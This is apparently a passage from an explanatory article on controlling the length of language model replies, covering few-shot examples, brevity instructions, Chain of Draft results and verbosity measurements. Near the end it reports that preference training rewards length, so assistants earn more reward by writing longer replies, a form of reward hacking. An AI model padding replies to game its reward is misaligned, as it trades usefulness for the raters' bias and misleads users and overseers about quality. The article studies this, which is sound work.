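excess = max(0, L − B)

For "Who wrote 1984?", the minimal answer, "George Orwell", has 13 characters. The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so its excess is 12.

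The team revised or removed requests when people kept disagreeing about the minimal answer. All the remaining requests call for a short reply, so a model that answered everything in three words would score very well. Requests for advice or an explanation are harder to score because people may disagree about how much the reply should cover.

### Three answers of twenty words

Suppose a prompt contains three simple questions, each with a 20-word answer. One asks why ice floats, and the answer is "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid water around it and floats on top." A user then asks how to change a flat tyre, which takes about 200 words to explain properly. These are some of the rules that fit the examples, with what each predicts for the tyre and for a question that needs only one word:

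| Rule | "Is the Moon a planet?" | "How do I change a flat tyre?" |
|---|---|---|
| Always write about 20 words | 20 words | 20 words |
| Always write one sentence | One sentence | One sentence, perhaps a long one |
| Write about 20 words for simple questions and the usual amount for others | 20 words | The model's usual length, perhaps 400 words |
| Write as little as the question permits | 1 word | About 200 words |

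A 20-word answer about the tyre could be "Loosen the nuts, jack up the car, swap the wheels, tighten the nuts, lower the car and tighten them again." But it doesn't mention the handbrake or where to put the jack, and a beginner who followed it could get hurt.

The examples favour the fixed-length rule over the concise rule because they are all the same length. If a fifth of all questions had concise answers of about 20 words, three questions chosen at random would all have such answers only once in 125 times. The fixed-length rule produces answers of that length every time, so the examples raise its odds against the concise rule by a factor of 125. However, the writer chose simple questions on purpose, which makes similar lengths less surprising under the concise rule. The fixed-length rule should also start with a low prior, because few real authors answer everything in 20 words.

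### How far models copy length

Models tend to match the length of their examples. URIAL's full, carefully styled examples led to replies more than twice as long as plain examples did. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that short example answers made instruction-tuned models write substantially shorter stories. In *GRAD* (2025), a model wrote short, focused examples for each problem. The answers were more concise than with retrieved examples, and fewer of them reached the 256-token limit. The examples also differed in content, so length may not be the only cause.

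*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) found that models learned to associate a label with longer or shorter inputs even when the average lengths differed by only a few tokens. The study varied the length of the inputs rather than the replies.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, studied how few-shot prompting works inside Llama-3.2-3B. They gave the model five examples of a simple task, such as repeating a word, then replaced its activations at the examples' outputs with activations from another task. Sometimes the model switched to the other task. The switch worked every time in one test where both tasks repeated a word twice, but never when one of them repeated it three or more times. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores a template of the output, including its number of tokens. Their best-known switch doesn't fit that conclusion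 well, because it worked 94% of the time between a task with one-word outputs and a task with two-word outputs. All the outputs were very short, so the result may not apply to paragraphs.

### Asking for a length

An instruction can also shorten replies, but the effect varies between models. In *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), an instruction alone cut token counts by 17.5% in Mistral-7B and 68.4% in Qwen2.5-3B. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that a request for brief answers shortened replies by 60% in large models and 15% in small ones. Model size does not reliably predict the effect, however, since the smaller model in the first study showed the larger reduction.

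*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 models target lengths from 16 to 8,192 words and scored them from 0 to 100. Nineteen models scored above 90 when the instruction set an upper limit, but 23 scored below 60 when it specified an exact length. The high scores are evidence only of brevity, because a reply can stay under an upper limit and still leave out something essential.

Adding an example to the instruction has mixed results. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked for summaries of government reports and for biographies, each with a target of 100 to 400 words. These are the average errors in words:

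| Task and model | Instruction | Instruction and one example | Instruction and a running count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Qwen3-4B | 71 | 104 | 32 |
| Summaries, Qwen3-8B | 61 | 141 | 21 |
| Summaries, Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 51 | 16 |
| Biographies, Qwen3-4B | 28 | 29 | 19 |
| Biographies, Qwen3-8B | 55 | 39 | 9 |
| Biographies, Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 29 | 22 |

An example can show a target length, but it doesn't help a model keep count. The example made every model worse at summaries and helped two of the three with biographies. For the running count, a program inserted the word count so far at the end of each sentence. This helped in every case, because the models were poor at estimating the length of their own longer texts.

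### Chain of Draft

The best evidence that examples can teach a model what to leave out comes from mathematics. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) told models to reason step by step in at most five words per step and gave them hand-written examples. In one problem, Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some to Denny and now has 12. Ordinary written reasoning takes several sentences to work out how many he gave away, while the draft is just 20 − x = 12, so x = 20 − 12 = 8.

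The team compared drafts with full reasoning and with answers alone on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. They then removed the examples but kept the instructions:

| Model and method | Correct, with examples | Tokens, with examples | Correct, without | Tokens, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer only | 53.3% | 1 | 56.9% | 2 |
| GPT-4o, full reasoning | 95.4% | 205 | 94.8% | 278 |
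| GPT-4o, drafts | 91.1% | 44 | 84.4% | 76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer only | 64.6% | 1 | 61.9% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, full reasoning | 95.8% | 190 | 90.4% | 249 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drafts | 91.4% | 40 | 65.5% | 74 |

With examples, drafts used about a fifth as many tokens as full reasoning, and accuracy was just over 4 points lower. That is a good tradeoff for many purposes, although GPT-4o's error rate nearly doubled, from 4.6% to 8.9%. On questions about dates, sports and coin flips, drafts were at least as accurate as full reasoning in five of six comparisons. Length fell most on the sports questions, where Claude's replies shrank from 189 tokens to 14 and its accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.3%.

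Without the examples, drafts became almost twice as long and much less accurate. Claude lost 26 points and did only slightly better than when it gave the answer alone. Accuracy fell far less with full reasoning, so most of the drop was specific to drafts. Xu and colleagues suspect that models' training data contains little reasoning written as short drafts. If so, the examples showed the models which parts of the reasoning to keep, which the five-word limit left unspecified.

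Xu and colleagues didn't test the examples without the instruction, but Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Eight examples of terse reasoning, with no instruction, shortened the reasoning of every model they tried. Adding "Be concise" to an ordinary prompt cut length on GSM8K by only about 12% on average, and by less than 1% in two models specialised for mathematics. A much stricter instruction halved the average length but also cut accuracy by 39%.

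Drafts probably work so well because the problems are uniform. Nearly every GSM8K problem takes a few steps of arithmetic, and the same kinds of words, such as names and the restated question, are unnecessary each time. The limit applies to each step, not the whole reply, so a harder problem can still have more steps. Nobody needs to read the working as long as the final answer is right. In the tyre case, the working is the answer, and what it can leave out depends on what the reader already knows.

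Drafts saved a smaller share of tokens on less uniform work. *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering* (Yang, 2025) adapted the method to 300 real software problems, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Drafts needed 55% as many tokens as full reasoning, compared with about 21% on GSM8K. Yang attributes the difference to the complexity of the tasks, but the count also included the code itself, which shorter reasoning doesn't necessarily shorten. Small models lost more accuracy even on GSM8K, where Llama 3.2 3B fell from 70.7% with full reasoning to 52.5% with drafts.

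### Varied lengths and edited pairs

A writer can rule out a fixed length by varying the length of the example answers. In the case above, they could add a one-word answer, "No", to the question about the Moon and a 200-word answer on how to change the tyre. The examples would still fit a rule to write at length whenever a question starts with "How do I". Adding "How do I turn on my headlights?" with a one-line answer would exclude that rule too.

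Munkhbat and colleagues warn that a few fixed examples may make a model's reasoning too short for hard problems and needlessly long for easy ones. To avoid this, they generated many solutions to each problem, some with terse examples in the prompt and some without, and fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct one. This shortened output by 30% on average with almost no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was larger for easy problems than for hard ones.

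They also tried choosing the shortest solutions from the whole collection, regardless of problem. This cut output to 64% of its original length instead of 71%, but accuracy fell to 96% of its original level instead of 99%. This method favours problems that happen to have short solutions, so comparing solutions to the same problem comes closer to selecting for concision. Munkhbat and colleagues didn't test whether examples of varied length in a prompt would have a similar effect.

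Another option is to show a long answer next to its shortened form, so that the prompt shows what the writer cut. IBM's *Few-shot steering of model behavior* demonstrates this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Asked how many ounces are in a pint, the model first replied, "There are 16 fluid ounces in a pint." When given eight example questions, each with a wordy answer to avoid and a short one to imitate, it replied "16".

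This is a single test. Every question in the prompt has an answer of one or two words, so the pairs also fit a rule of replying with just a name or a number. Some of the cuts remove useful information, such as the fact that water boils at 100°C at sea level. To show concision in longer answers, the pairs would have to include longer answers, some with details that the writer chose to keep.

Such pairs are long. IBM's eight questions and sixteen answers total about 200 words, and including them shortened the reply by seven words. A pair for the tyre question might need 600 words. Caching makes long examples much cheaper to reuse, but an instruction to be brief is still far shorter.

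### Why assistants are wordy

Examples of short answers often have to counteract an assistant's training. In the tests by Borisov and colleagues, the least wordy of 76 assistants was GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, with a typical excess of 23 characters. GPT-5.2 averaged 87. Its answers ran only about 21 characters over on requests for one line of code, but 190 over on unclear messages such as a row of dots, where a short request for clarification would have been enough. Newer models were slightly wordier overall, but the trend was weak.

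Training on preferences is part of why models write long replies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that people often find complex answers hard to judge and tend to rate longer ones higher. A reward model trained on those ratings learns to favour length, so the assistant earns more reward by writing more. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that longer replies accounted for most of the gain in reward in three settings. Rewarding length alone produced most of the improvement that the full method had brought over fine-tuning. Using a model as the judge may make this worse, since Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did.

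Some of this preference is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want the detail and evidence in a longer answer. The preference also varies between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. One, based on the older model DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% when it was concise. The other four, based on Llama and Qwen, did better when the correct solution was concise.

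Examples can keep a model from writing too much, at least on narrow tasks, as the mathematics results show. But the length of the examples alone doesn't always determine the length of the reply. On the sports questions, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude the same examples of ordinary reasoning, and GPT-4o wrote 29 tokens on average while Claude wrote 189. Terse examples and the five-word limit together reduced the averages to 15 for GPT-4o and 14 for Claude.

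Anthropic's system prompts for general use tell Claude to answer very simple questions concisely and complex or open-ended ones thoroughly. The three 20-word answers would not show whether this rule applies. Claude still has to judge which kind of question it has received and how much detail a thorough answer needs.
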